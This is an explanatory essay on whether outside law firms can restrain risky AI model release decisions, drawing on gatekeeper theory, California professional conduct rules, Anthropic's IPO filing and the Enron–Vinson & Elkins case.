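# Outside lawyers as a check on risky AI development decisions

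## What outside lawyers do for AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI models hire law firms, known as outside counsel, to help with contracts, lawsuits, regulation and financing. In-house counsel are lawyers on the company's own payroll, who work under a general counsel. Some of outside counsel's work bears on whether the company takes a dangerous step. A firm may advise on a new model before launch, read a safety statement before the company publishes it, or question staff after something has gone wrong.

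The decisions at issue are release decisions, meaning a developer's choice to deploy a model, publicly or only among its own staff, or to continue training it. Writers on corporate misconduct use the word gatekeeper for a private party who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding a service or approval that the wrongdoer needs. The usual example is an auditor who refuses to sign a company's accounts. Whether a law firm can play a similar role for an AI developer depends on whom the firm works for, what it gets to see and who makes the release decision.

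### Hired firms and staff lawyers

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just over a hundred people when its general counsel, Che Chang, joined as its second lawyer in 2021. By late 2025 the legal team alone had about a hundred people, Chang said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's GC Chang Shares Insights from 'Extremely Stressful' Job* (2025). Chang's team leaders now pick most of the outside firms, looking for the top specialists in each field, but make the strategic choices themselves. Outside counsel is "one of the factors and one of the inputs", and the staff lawyers remain responsible for the outcome.

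Staff lawyers also know the product better. Chang listed upcoming launches and the state of research as part of an ordinary week's business. The firms bring deep knowledge of copyright or corporate law, but Chang said that until recently nobody in those fields knew AI. The outside work discussed in the interview was on matters such as lawsuits and corporate structure. Safety testing did not come up. This is weak evidence, since the podcast was about hiring lawyers, but it fits the general pattern that a firm's knowledge of a model comes mostly from what people at the company choose to tell it.

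Each American state sets its own conduct rules for lawyers, usually by adapting the American Bar Association's Model Rules. California's rules matter here because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Under the State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), a lawyer must give candid and independent advice, but ordinarily has no duty to start investigating a client's affairs or to offer advice the client has said it does not want.

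The two kinds of lawyer differ most in how they are paid. A large firm has many clients, while a staff lawyer has one employer and often holds its stock options. The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 21-0003* (2025), a draft open for comment until November 2025, considers a general counsel at a software company whose options vest over five years, or at once if another company buys the business. The draft quotes California's supreme court, which found the economic dependence of in-house counsel "indistinguishable from that of other corporate managers". Even so, it concludes that ordinary options create no significant conflict at the start of the job. Conflicts can arise later, such as when the lawyer must advise on a merger or on disclosing bad financial news. By the same reasoning, a general counsel whose shares would jump in value after a successful launch has a personal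 stake in whether to advise delaying it. Outside lawyers can have the same problem, since the American Bar Association lets them take a client's stock in place of fees if they meet certain conditions.

In-house and outside lawyers owe the client the same duties, as the draft opinion stresses, but an outside firm usually risks less by objecting. A general counsel who objects too often may lose a livelihood, while a firm may lose one client among hundreds. However, the company can also exclude a firm more easily. People will notice if it dismisses its general counsel, but removing a firm can be as simple as sending the next question to a different one.

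### The company is the client

California's Rule 1.13 requires a company's lawyers to treat their client as "the organization itself", acting through its authorised directors, officers and other representatives. The chief executive may therefore choose the firm, brief it and approve its bills without being its client. If an executive's interests conflict with the company's, the lawyer must tell the executive that the company is the client. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* contains the same duty, and both rules derive from the Model Rules.

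A leadership dispute at OpenAI tested the principle in November 2023. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By 20 November nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. Two days later Altman returned under a new board. The lawyers' client throughout was the company, though the people entitled to speak for it changed. Under Rule 1.13 the lawyers owed their loyalty to the company, but the rule could not determine which side was right about what was good for it.

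The rule also leaves out members of the public whom a model might injure, because they are not the firm's clients. The lawyer considers their safety only where harm to them would also break a law, hurt the company or trouble the people who run it.

### Where a firm touches a risky decision

A law firm can come into contact with a risky decision at five points:

- Before a launch, the firm can advise whether releasing the model would break any law. There is more law to read than there used to be. Developers' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, as the research centre GovAI notes in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.
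- During testing, the firm can commission or direct the safety tests itself, in the hope of keeping the results away from people who might later sue.
- When the company speaks in public, the firm can review what it says about safety, including what it tells investors in securities filings.
- After an incident, such as a harmful act by a model or the theft of one, the firm can advise on which authorities the company must notify, which records it must keep and what it should say.
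- When the directors want to know what happened inside their own company, they can hire a firm to interview staff and report back, as OpenAI's did after Altman's dismissal.

The securities work is the easiest to observe because the filings are public. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public. Law360's *Wilson Sonsini, Freshfields Advise Anthropic's IPO Filing* names the two firms that guided the filing, and Bar & Bench's *Which law firms are advising on Anthropic's IPO?* (2026) adds Cravath, Orrick and Cleary Gottlieb. The filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

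Most of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing concern money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that it contains little for anyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He found only a brief mention of existential risk and judged that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Outsiders can't tell which sentences the lawyers wrote or struck out. But securities law mainly covers what an investor would need to know, so the law firms could have done their job well and still produced the document that Chakravorti objects to.

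Lawyers can also influence a release long before it happens, by designing the bodies that will later oversee it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who gain the power, over time, to elect a majority of the company's board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* and say they served as Anthropic's outside counsel. Berger and Simmerman are partners at Wilson Sonsini, the firm that later worked on the share sale. How much this improved safety is open to dispute. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

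### Who decides on a release

Executives at AI developers make release decisions, sometimes alongside or under an internal safety board (a panel that reviews models before launch) or a committee of directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out the company's procedure. Staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already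 create.

Neither that procedure nor the policy's list of governance measures gives a lawyer a vote. Legal considerations appear mainly as grounds for redacting parts of the published report. At OpenAI, the power again belongs to directors. Guidelines from December 2023 let the board hold back a model that the company's leadership had judged safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). Fan and Nguyen also look to directors for the check, and want corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups.

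Usually no law requires a developer to get a lawyer's approval before releasing a model. Under a comment to California's Rule of Professional Conduct 1.13, lawyers ordinarily must accept the organisation's decisions on policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk", even when they doubt those decisions are wise. They can refer an important matter to higher authority in the company, and in some cases of illegality they must. A law firm that wants to stop a release therefore has to persuade someone or withhold something the company needs.

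### Lawful and safe

A legal sign-off is a statement, written or oral, that lawyers see no legal bar to a decision. It can easily be mistaken for a judgment that the decision is safe. Suppose tests leave a developer unsure whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A lawyer asked whether the developer may release the model looks for a statute, a contract or a public promise that forbids it. If there is none, the right legal answer is yes, even though the uncertainty about the virus remains. Conversely, a harmless model can be released unlawfully because somebody missed a filing.

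Anthropic's policy distinguishes safety from legal compliance. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the definitions and thresholds in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. In practice, the two overlap. If a company falsely tells investors or regulators that it has tested a model in a certain way, the safety failing is also a legal one, and a lawyer has firm grounds to object. The more a developer has promised publicly, or the more the law requires of it, the more of the safety question a lawyer is competent to judge.

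A comment to California's Rule 2.1 lets lawyers raise moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as legal ones, so a firm can tell a client that a lawful launch would be reckless. Nothing obliges the firm to do so, and few firms have anyone who could judge the virus question on its merits. Inside the company, people can shorten "the lawyers see no legal bar" to "legal has cleared it" as they pass the message on. The lawyers may not have cleared it at all, as in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

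### Privilege and confidentiality

Two kinds of secrecy cover this work, and people often confuse them. The first applies when someone tries to compel disclosure. Attorney-client privilege, a rule of evidence, keeps confidential communications made for legal advice out of court, and work-product protection shields material that lawyers prepare for litigation they expect. The second is the duty of confidentiality, a professional duty that binds the lawyer even when nobody has asked for information. A comment in Washington Courts' *Rules of Professional Conduct (RPC)* makes this distinction, using the wording of the Model Rules.

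The duty of confidentiality also covers more information than privilege does. Privilege is limited to communications, as the treatise chapter *§ 38.02 Professional Responsibility Distinguished* explains, while the ethical rule covers everything the lawyer learns through the representation, whatever the source. If an engineer tells the company's outside counsel in confidence that a safety test failed, so that the firm can give legal advice, privilege may let the company refuse to produce that conversation in a lawsuit. The duty of confidentiality stops the lawyer from telling a regulator or a journalist about the failed test, and would do so even if the lawyer had heard about it from a supplier. The duty also covers what employees tell the firm in an internal investigation, according to a comment on Rule 1.13 reproduced in Association of Corporate Counsel course material, ACC (2022). The client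 can consent to disclosure, and the duty has exceptions, which are narrow in California.

The outside experts who review Anthropic's Risk Reports work on quite different terms from outside lawyers. The policy asks them to publish their findings, bars them from holding a financial interest in the company, and lets them criticise it as long as they keep its technical and security secrets. A law firm that reached the same conclusions could ordinarily share them only with its client.

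### Restraint or legal cover

A law firm's involvement could restrain a risky decision or give it legal cover. To restrain it, the firm could find that a launch would break a law or make a public statement false, tell someone with the power to act, and refuse to help if the warning fails, leading the company to delay or change the release. Legal cover is legal advice that makes a risky decision look examined or permitted when the advice never addressed the risk. Even an honest lawyer can provide it by carefully answering a narrow question, if an executive then repeats the answer as though it settled a broad one. Legal cover is more likely with capture, the loss of a lawyer's independent judgment through dependence on the client's managers or identification with them.

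Outsiders have trouble judging how much lawyers restrain AI developers, because confidentiality hides some cases more than others. A firm that talked a developer out of a launch would normally leave no public trace, whereas a developer that went ahead can always say it took legal advice without revealing what the advice was. The known cases come disproportionately from lawsuits, leaks and scandals, so they probably make lawyers look less useful than they are, and counting them will not settle much. It is more informative to ask, for each engagement, what question the company put to the firm, what facts the firm had, who heard the answer, and whether the company needed anything that the firm could refuse to give.

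## When a gatekeeper can stop a client

The theory of gatekeepers comes mostly from writing on corporate fraud. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for others' misconduct that they might have prevented. Kraakman used the term gatekeeper liability for cases where they could have disrupted the misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The threat of this liability is attractive because it gives gatekeepers a reason to refuse before the damage is done, whereas a prosecutor has to find and punish the wrongdoer afterward.

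### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman set four conditions for conscripting gatekeepers in this way, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in a discussion of internet companies:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter it.
- Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or too weak.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
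- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper who has to suspect everyone is a nuisance to honest clients.

Gatekeepers do the job in different ways. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who look bad on some simple test, as a doorman turns away anyone without proof of age. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with the client, and so can monitor more complicated behaviour and influence it along the way. (Kraakman's scheme also has whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. For lawyers, the duty of confidentiality mostly rules that out.)

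A law firm acts as a bouncer when it turns down a client or refuses to sign a document, and as a chaperone when it has advised the same company for years and hears about plans early. The chaperone role seems more useful for AI safety, since no simple test separates a reckless release from a careful one, but it takes time to develop. A firm that a developer hires to answer one question about one launch knows too little to be a chaperone, and it may have nothing to withhold as a bouncer, such as a required signature.

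Even a well-informed gatekeeper is no use if they never withhold their support. In *Lawyer Exceptionalism in the Gatekeeping Wars*, Kim (2010) describes two lawyers for an equipment leasing company that was running out of cash. The company's loans contained a term that could force it to wind up its operations, and the chief executive was hiding this from investors. Both lawyers urged him several times to comply with the law. When he refused, they kept advising him, and at least one helped to prepare the misleading statements. The company later went bankrupt.

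### Lending a reputation

Kraakman's gatekeeper has a service to withhold, and John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, explained in *Understanding Enron* (2002) why that service is often valuable. Investors have little reason to believe a company that praises itself, but more reason to believe an auditor who has worked for hundreds of companies and would lose them all if caught lying for one. Coffee called such professionals "reputational intermediaries", who pledge their reputational capital to vouch for information. He included attorneys, along with auditors and securities analysts.

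On this theory, a gatekeeper should almost never help a client cheat, because one client's fees are small compared with the value of its reputation. But around 2000 it happened on a large scale. Enron was the most famous case, but *Gatekeeper Failures*, Fox's review of Coffee's later book on the subject, reports that hundreds of companies had to restate their accounts and that regulators sued scores of them.

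Coffee offered two explanations. The first is that during the 1990s, gatekeepers came to risk less and gain more by going along with a client. In 1994 the US Supreme Court held in Central Bank of Denver that private investors could not sue people for merely aiding a securities fraud, which reduced the legal risk to law firms and other advisers. Congress made investor lawsuits even harder the following year. Meanwhile, accounting firms were earning more from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, so they had more to lose by annoying them. The second explanation is the stock market bubble. When prices only go up, investors stop caring who vouched for the numbers, so a gatekeeper's good reputation is worth less to the companies that might pay for it.

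Lawmakers can restore liability if its decline was the problem. But if the bubble was the problem, gatekeepers will be weakest when investors are most excited about an industry, whatever the liability rules are. Concern for professional reputation may then provide little restraint during an AI boom.

Coffee's theory also fits auditors better than lawyers. Auditors issue opinions under their own names, for investors to read. A law firm's reputation is mainly among the people who hire law firms, and they may value something other than caution. When critics accused the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell of unethically aggressive tactics in the 1980s, its chairman replied that "clients like a law firm that's aggressive".

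### Clients who can shop around

That reply comes from Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*. Gilson's own subject was lawsuits that companies file to burden a competitor rather than to win, such as a baseless trade secrets claim against former employees who have started a rival business. He argued that lawyers can usually spot these suits because they have to learn the facts to draft the complaint, and that many would rather turn the work down because they value doing some good as well as making money. He quotes the statesman Elihu Root, who thought half of a decent lawyer's practice was telling would-be clients "that they are damned fools and should stop". Gilson asked why a client who hears this doesn't just hire another firm.

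Gilson argues that companies used to find it hard to switch law firms. A company without legal expertise could not tell which kind of lawyer it needed or which lawyers were good. It could not easily judge the work afterwards either, because a lost case may be the judge's fault and a well-drafted contract may never be tested. So companies stayed for decades with one firm, since a new one would have had to learn the business and earn the company's trust from scratch. In a 1959 survey of 286 manufacturers, three quarters kept outside counsel on a continuing basis. The difficulty of switching gave lawyers enough market power to refuse a client's request now and then without losing the client.

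Then companies hired better general counsel, many of them former partners at the same large firms. An experienced general counsel knows what the company needs, which specialist is good at it and whether the work was worth the bill, so the company no longer depends on any one firm. Gilson cites a Harvard study of thirteen large corporate legal departments. Some had once sent more than 30% of their outside spending to a single firm, but by 1983 none of those departments sent more than 20% to any one firm. The most prestigious lawyers may therefore have the least control over their clients, because they work for the companies with the most sophisticated legal staff.

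OpenAI, whose large legal team picks specialists for each field, looks like an extreme case of what Gilson described. In his account, the outside lawyer once knew more than the client about law, which was what mattered. He had no reason to consider a case like a new AI model, where the client knows far more than the lawyer about whether it is dangerous.

Gilson admits that his history is stylised and that he has no reliable data showing that lawyers were ever effective gatekeepers, so his account is best read as explaining when a lawyer's refusal would be effective. He suggests that power has moved from outside firms to the general counsel. If the general counsel now holds the knowledge that outside firms used to hold, the general counsel may be the better gatekeeper. A general counsel who opposes a plan can pick a firm likely to agree, brief it fully and use its opinion against the executives.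 One who favours the plan can use the same method to support it. Gilson also saw the risk that staff lawyers would come to identify with their fellow managers, which is one form of capture.

Accountants faced the same problem. Companies that disliked an auditor's view of a transaction would look for another auditor who agreed with them, a practice known as opinion shopping. In 1988 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, adopted rules that partly fixed this. A company that changes auditors must disclose certain disagreements with the old one and any earlier consultation with the new one on the disputed point. Switching auditors to hide something therefore makes little sense, because the disclosure would reveal it. No similar rule applies to law firms, so a developer that dislikes one firm's advice about a release can get a second opinion without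 telling anyone about the first.

### What refusal costs the firm

Suppose an AI developer wants to sell shares and needs a letter from its law firm stating that the firm knows of nothing misleading in the prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. The firm suspects that one passage misdescribes the developer's safety tests. It can sign the letter anyway or refuse until the developer corrects the passage.

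Suppose the firm expects $20 million in future profit from the client. If the firm signs, there is a 5% chance that the truth comes out and people blame the firm. It would then pay $60 million in damages beyond its insurance and lose $140 million of business from other clients. The expected cost of signing is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million.

A law firm's expected loss from refusing depends on how likely the client is to leave. If a replacement firm would need four months to learn the business, the developer will probably complain but fix the passage. Say the chance that it leaves is 30%. If it can hire another firm within a week, say the chance is 90%.

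| | Replacement takes four months | Replacement takes a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that refusing loses the client | 30% | 90% |
| Expected cost of refusing | $6 million | $18 million |
| Expected cost of signing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cheaper choice for the firm | Refuse | Sign |

In general, refusing is cheaper when q × V is less than p × (L + R), where q is the chance of losing the client, V is what the client is worth, p is the chance of exposure and blame, L is the liability and R is the lost reputation. Refusing becomes cheaper once the chance of exposure passes 3% if replacement is slow, or 9% if it is quick. The prospectus and the firm's honesty are the same in both columns. Partners with a conscience might refuse in both, but in the right-hand column it would cost them an expected $8 million.

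Quick replacement also weakens a refusal after the firm has made it. The developer has a strong reason to correct the passage if replacing the firm would be slow, but if it would be quick, the refusal may only delay the sale by a week. Suppose ten other firms could do the work, and each would refuse with 80% probability, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten refuse is only about 11%, so the developer finds a willing firm roughly nine times out of ten. If only three firms were acceptable, the chance that they all refuse would rise to about 51%. Assuming independence favors the developer, since a second firm may well ask why the first one left. Still, a developer that can approach enough firms can find one to work on a bad plan even when most would refuse.

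The example treats the firm as one person, which makes the firm look safer than it is. A partner who brings in this client and few others may lose most of a year's income by refusing to sign, while the partners in other offices share the damage from signing.

### What liability does to the market

The obvious response is to raise L, the firm's liability. Judges tried something like this with the baseless lawsuits that interested Gilson. From 1938 to 1976, only nineteen reported cases dealt with penalties for lawyers under the relevant federal rule, and courts imposed penalties in three of them. After a tougher version of the rule took effect in 1983, there were 688 reported cases in about four years. Penalties had become a real threat, but Gilson doubted that they were large enough. Almost half of those in one sample were under $5,000, and the client may end up paying them anyway.

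Higher liability may also drive away honest clients while wrongdoers stay. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover it. A company planning a fraud will pay the higher price because it expects to gain a lot from the gatekeeper's service, but an honest company expects only an ordinary gain and may decide the service isn't worth it. In the invented example, liability alone adds $3 million to the expected cost of signing for a suspect client. If the firm can't tell suspect clients from honest ones, it has to spread such costs across everybody's fees.

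Hamdani weighs this against the benefit that firms with more at stake will monitor their clients more closely. Which effect is larger depends on how well the firm can tell honest clients from dishonest ones. If it can do this well, dishonest clients pay more or get turned away, and honest ones are mostly unaffected. Otherwise, liability is more like a tax on legal advice that honest clients pay too. Judging an AI developer's safety claims is hard for a law firm, so there is a real risk that liability would have this effect on AI developers. Because a developer can usually release a model without a lawyer's approval, a careful company facing higher fees could ask for less advice.

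A gatekeeper that fears liability may also protect itself instead of the public. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this as a well-known flaw of holding gatekeepers liable, along with their financial dependence on the clients they are supposed to monitor. A law firm can easily protect itself by narrowing the question, stating assumptions and leaving out subjects it finds dangerous. The resulting letter may be accurate but do little to prevent harm.

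*Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), by Eckstein and Shapira, examines the outside experts whom companies hire to help them obey the law, such as those who conduct racial equity audits or check environmental disclosures. The corporate insiders who choose these experts do not necessarily want them to interfere with profits. The experts also rarely face lawsuits, even after major failures, because several legal doctrines make them very hard to sue. Eckstein and Shapira propose that companies get credit for hiring an outside expert only if the expert is subject to a meaningful threat of liability or at least some transparency. They also want shareholders to be able to inspect documents about the expert's work. If regulators applied this approach to AI, a developer could no longer cite a secret legal review as evidence of care.

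### Whether clients would talk to a lawyer who polices them

Lawyers have long objected that policing clients would defeat its own purpose. An executive who thinks the company's lawyer may block a plan, or tell somebody about it, will say less, so the lawyer will have fewer chances to talk the executive out of it. Courts protect legal communications partly for this reason. *Professor Asks The Wrong Question About Lawyers' Role*, a post on a California corporate law blog, also argues on principle that clients are entitled to advocates and advisers "who are not also surrogates for the government".

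Kim thinks the profession wins this argument largely because of what people picture. They associate "lawyer" with someone defending an accused person in court and "gatekeeper" with an auditor, but a lawyer who drafts a prospectus is not defending anyone at a trial. People also picture the client as a human being with secrets, when the client is the company. An executive who hides a fraud from the company's lawyers is hiding it from the client's representatives, so a lawyer who resists that executive betrays nobody. In a later book chapter, *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* (2021), Kim argues that the case for giving lawyers gatekeeping duties is strong.

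This seems right about loyalty, but it doesn't fully answer the practical worry. A company can only speak through its people, and if they stop talking, its lawyers will know less, whoever the client is. A better reply is that clients often have to talk. Auditors have much stronger public duties than lawyers, yet companies open their books to them because a company can't sell shares without audited accounts. Gilson makes the same point about lawsuits, where a lawyer can hardly draft a complaint without learning what happened. The candour objection is therefore strongest where the client can do without the lawyer. This makes lawyers a weaker check on AI releases, because a developer that finds its lawyers too inquisitive can stop consulting them.

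Keeping quiet with lawyers does harm when someone is unsure whether a plan is legal and would have dropped it if told that it wasn't. Nothing useful is lost when an executive who would have ignored the advice keeps quiet. A duty that applies only to clear and serious illegality should not scare many of the unsure people into silence. A vague duty to prevent "unsafe" decisions might, because an engineer with an honest doubt about a test result could not predict what the lawyers would do with it.

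The argument so far assumes that more legal advice is a good thing. The economist Steven Shavell examined that assumption in *Legal Advice About Contemplated Acts* (1988) by separating the value of advice to the client from its value to society. Suppose a company is considering an act that might harm others, and doesn't know what penalty it would face. If the expected penalty matches the expected harm, learning the penalty leads the company to weigh the harm properly, and both the company and society gain. If the expected penalty is much smaller than the harm, perhaps because the law has gaps or violations are hard to detect, advice can make things worse, because a company that would have held back for fear of a larger penalty learns how small it is and goes ahead.

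Some AI releases could fit the second description. A developer might delay a model because its executives wrongly believe that a state safety law forbids the launch. A competent lawyer would correct them. This would be proper advice that serves the client, but it would expose the public to a risk that the misunderstanding had been holding back. Equally, a developer might learn from its lawyer about a testing requirement and delay the launch to meet it. Candour helps the public only to the extent that it causes such delays more often than it ends them, and that depends on how much of the danger the law covers.

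### A share offering and a release

American share offerings come closer than releases to meeting Kraakman's conditions, because the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, normally refuse to complete the sale without letters from law firms, usually both the company's firm and their own. Underwriters can be liable to investors for a misleading prospectus, but have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care, and the letters help prove that they did. In one type of letter, the firm gives legal opinions, such as that the company has validly issued the shares. In another, the negative assurance letter, the firm says that nothing has come to its attention that leads it to believe the prospectus contains a material falsehood or omission. It normally excludes the financial statements, which are the auditors' job, and says that it has not independently verified the rest.

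Gilson distinguishes gates that a statute creates from gates that a buyer insists on. His example is a private placement, a share sale to selected investors that is exempt from registration with the SEC. Such a sale typically needs a lawyer's opinion that the exemption applies, so a lawyer who finds that it doesn't apply can stop the sale by declining to write the opinion. The negative assurance letter in a public offering is a gate that a buyer insists on. The release of an AI model normally has neither kind of gate, because neither the law nor customers require a lawyer's opinion.

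Kraakman's conditions show how much difference this makes, starting with the condition that ordinary penalties fall short. In share offerings they partly do. A company can owe investors large sums for a misleading prospectus, but executives still sometimes gamble that nobody will find out. Penalties could fall much further short for a dangerous model, because the harm might exceed everything the developer owns. But Kraakman was writing about misconduct, and a reckless release may not break any law, in which case lawyers would have no rule to enforce.

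Private incentives leave a role for the law in both cases, but for different reasons. Firms that work on share offerings deal repeatedly with the same few underwriters and would not want to mislead them, so they already have some reason to be careful, though Coffee showed how such reasons can fade. A firm that tells a developer that no law forbids a launch has very little at stake in what the model later does. The answer may have been correct, and the public will probably never see it, so the expected loss from saying yes, in terms of the earlier example, is close to zero.

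The two cases differ most in reliability. A developer in the middle of a share sale can't easily swap firms, since the new one would have to do its own investigation and the underwriters would want to know what had happened. The underwriters also have their own lawyers, so the developer would have to satisfy two firms. Having several gatekeepers also has a drawback. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an earlier article by Tuch, describes them as interdependent, and each may assume that another has checked. Before a release, however, a developer can replace the firm, ask a narrower question or go ahead with no legal opinion.

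A gatekeeper's power to stop a client has no effect if the gatekeeper doesn't use it. Kim describes a merger involving National Student Marketing, which sold goods and services to students. Just before the deal closed, the parties learned that the company's interim figures were badly wrong. The reported profit of about $700,000 should have been a loss of about $80,000. Shareholders had already approved the merger on the old figures. The lawyers on both sides knew the facts and had all the power that the theory calls for, but each had a client who wanted to close that day. They gave opinions that the transaction complied with the law, and it went through. The SEC sued the firms in 1972, and the court later said that the parties should have stopped and gone back to the shareholders.

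The last consideration is the cost of detection. In a share offering, lawyers already read contracts and board minutes and question managers, so spotting a false statement about a lawsuit costs little extra. A false statement about safety testing is harder to spot, but a firm can at least compare the prospectus with the test reports and ask the people who wrote them. To decide whether a model is safe to release, the firm would need to judge whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the model might behave differently outside them. It would have to hire experts for this, and the developer or a regulator could hire those experts directly. On Kraakman's reasoning, the experts would often be more natural gatekeepers than the lawyers, provided that someone gave them the power to block a release.

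Securities law protects investors, so the firm can sign a prospectus that admits the model is dangerous and was tested little. Even so, a developer that has to describe its tests accurately might decide to run better ones.

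## Choosing, instructing and paying the firm

A company that hires a law firm chooses the firm, instructs it, and decides what question it will answer and which people and documents it may consult. These choices can determine much of what the firm finds. The company also pays the firm, and may be asking its lawyers about deals they worked on. Confidentiality usually hides these arrangements. The energy company Enron is an exception, because its bankruptcy in December 2001 led to investigations that made much of its lawyers' work public.

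### Enron and Vinson & Elkins

Enron's reported profits depended heavily on special purpose entities, separate businesses that it set up to buy its assets or insure it against losses. Accounting rules let Enron treat such an entity as independent if an outside owner controlled it and had invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets. The supposed outsider was often a partnership that Enron's own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed. In one group of deals, the Raptors, the entities promised to cover Enron's losses on certain investments, but they backed that promise mostly with Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), who conducted an inquiry for Enron's board, estimated in *Report of Investigation* that such deals had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

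The Houston firm Vinson & Elkins was Enron's main outside counsel. Its annual fees from Enron rose from $18.6 million in 1997 to $42.8 million in 2000 and totaled about $162 million over five years, according to *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003). The firm worked on about 66 of the entity deals. For many of them, it wrote legal opinions that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, required before it would accept the accounting. So Vinson & Elkins could often refuse to write a document that Enron needed, which lawyers advising on an AI release usually cannot do.

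Batson described several occasions when a refusal would have been appropriate. In one deal, the firm gave an opinion that let Enron book a $20 million gain, although the firm knew that the relevant feature of the deal had no valid business purpose. In 2001 it advised on leaving Fastow's partnership earnings out of a document for shareholders. The firm didn't know how much he had earned, but it knew he wanted to keep the figure from the board.

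### The review of Sherron Watkins's warning

Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, wrote to Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001. She thought the Raptor accounting was wrong and feared that the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She wanted independent lawyers and auditors to investigate, but wrote "Can't use V&E due to conflict", as quoted by the news site AccessWDUN. The conflict was that V&E had written opinions on some of the deals.

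Lay gave the letter to the general counsel, James Derrick, who had spent 20 years at Vinson & Elkins before he joined Enron. They decided to hire the firm anyway, because it already knew the deals and could work faster than a newcomer. Both men saw the drawback, according to Derrick, so they limited the firm to a preliminary review of whether the facts called for a full investigation by independent lawyers and accountants.

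Derrick and the firm then agreed that the lawyers would not second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyse every deal in detail or interview people who had left Enron. Over the next two weeks the lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers, six of them executive vice presidents or higher, and two Andersen partners. After that they interviewed Watkins. Most of their documents came from the head lawyer of the finance division, the division Watkins was complaining about.

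The firm sent Derrick its written report on 15 October. *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), a set of course materials by two law professors, reproduces the letter. The lawyers wrote that Enron and Andersen both acknowledged the accounting was "creative and aggressive", but that nobody had reason to think it technically improper. They warned that the deals had "bad cosmetics" and carried a serious risk of bad publicity and lawsuits, but concluded that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors. On 16 October Enron announced charges of $1.01 billion, and less than seven weeks later it was bankrupt.

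Some of the reasoning in the letter was circular. Vinson & Elkins relied on Andersen's approval of the accounting when it advised that the accounting needed no further review, but Andersen had relied on Vinson & Elkins's legal opinions when it approved the accounting for many of Enron's deals. The lawyers also relied on the people under suspicion. Watkins had heard a rumour that Fastow had a handshake deal under which his partnership would never lose money with Enron. Such a deal would have invalidated the accounting. The lawyers asked Fastow, who denied it. In 2006, Fastow testified at the criminal trial of Lay and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, that he had received secret assurances of this kind.

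### Two verdicts and the firm's defence

The board's investigators wrote that the review's scope and process had "largely predetermined" its result. In the same passage, which Baird and Picker also reproduce, they explain that they found the worst problems only by examining the deals in detail and consulting accountants, and Vinson & Elkins had agreed not to do either. They also said that they hadn't investigated the firm's review or been asked to, so their criticism concerns how Enron and the firm designed the review and is little evidence of the lawyers' motives. The investigators had an interest in the matter, since they worked for Enron's board. An Andersen partner dismissed their report as a "self-review" that shifted the blame to others, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

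Batson came from outside the company and was harsher. He concluded that a court could find that the firm had committed malpractice or helped Enron's officers breach their duties. One ground was that the firm took on the Watkins review without fully disclosing its own role in the deals or the fact that its lawyers had earlier shared some of Watkins's worries. Derrick might be liable too, for failing to find out how deeply the firm was involved before helping to hire it. Batson asked only whether there was enough evidence to put a claim before a jury, so none of this is a finding of liability. He also noted a likely defence, that a court might bar or reduce Enron's claims because its own officers took part in the wrongdoing.

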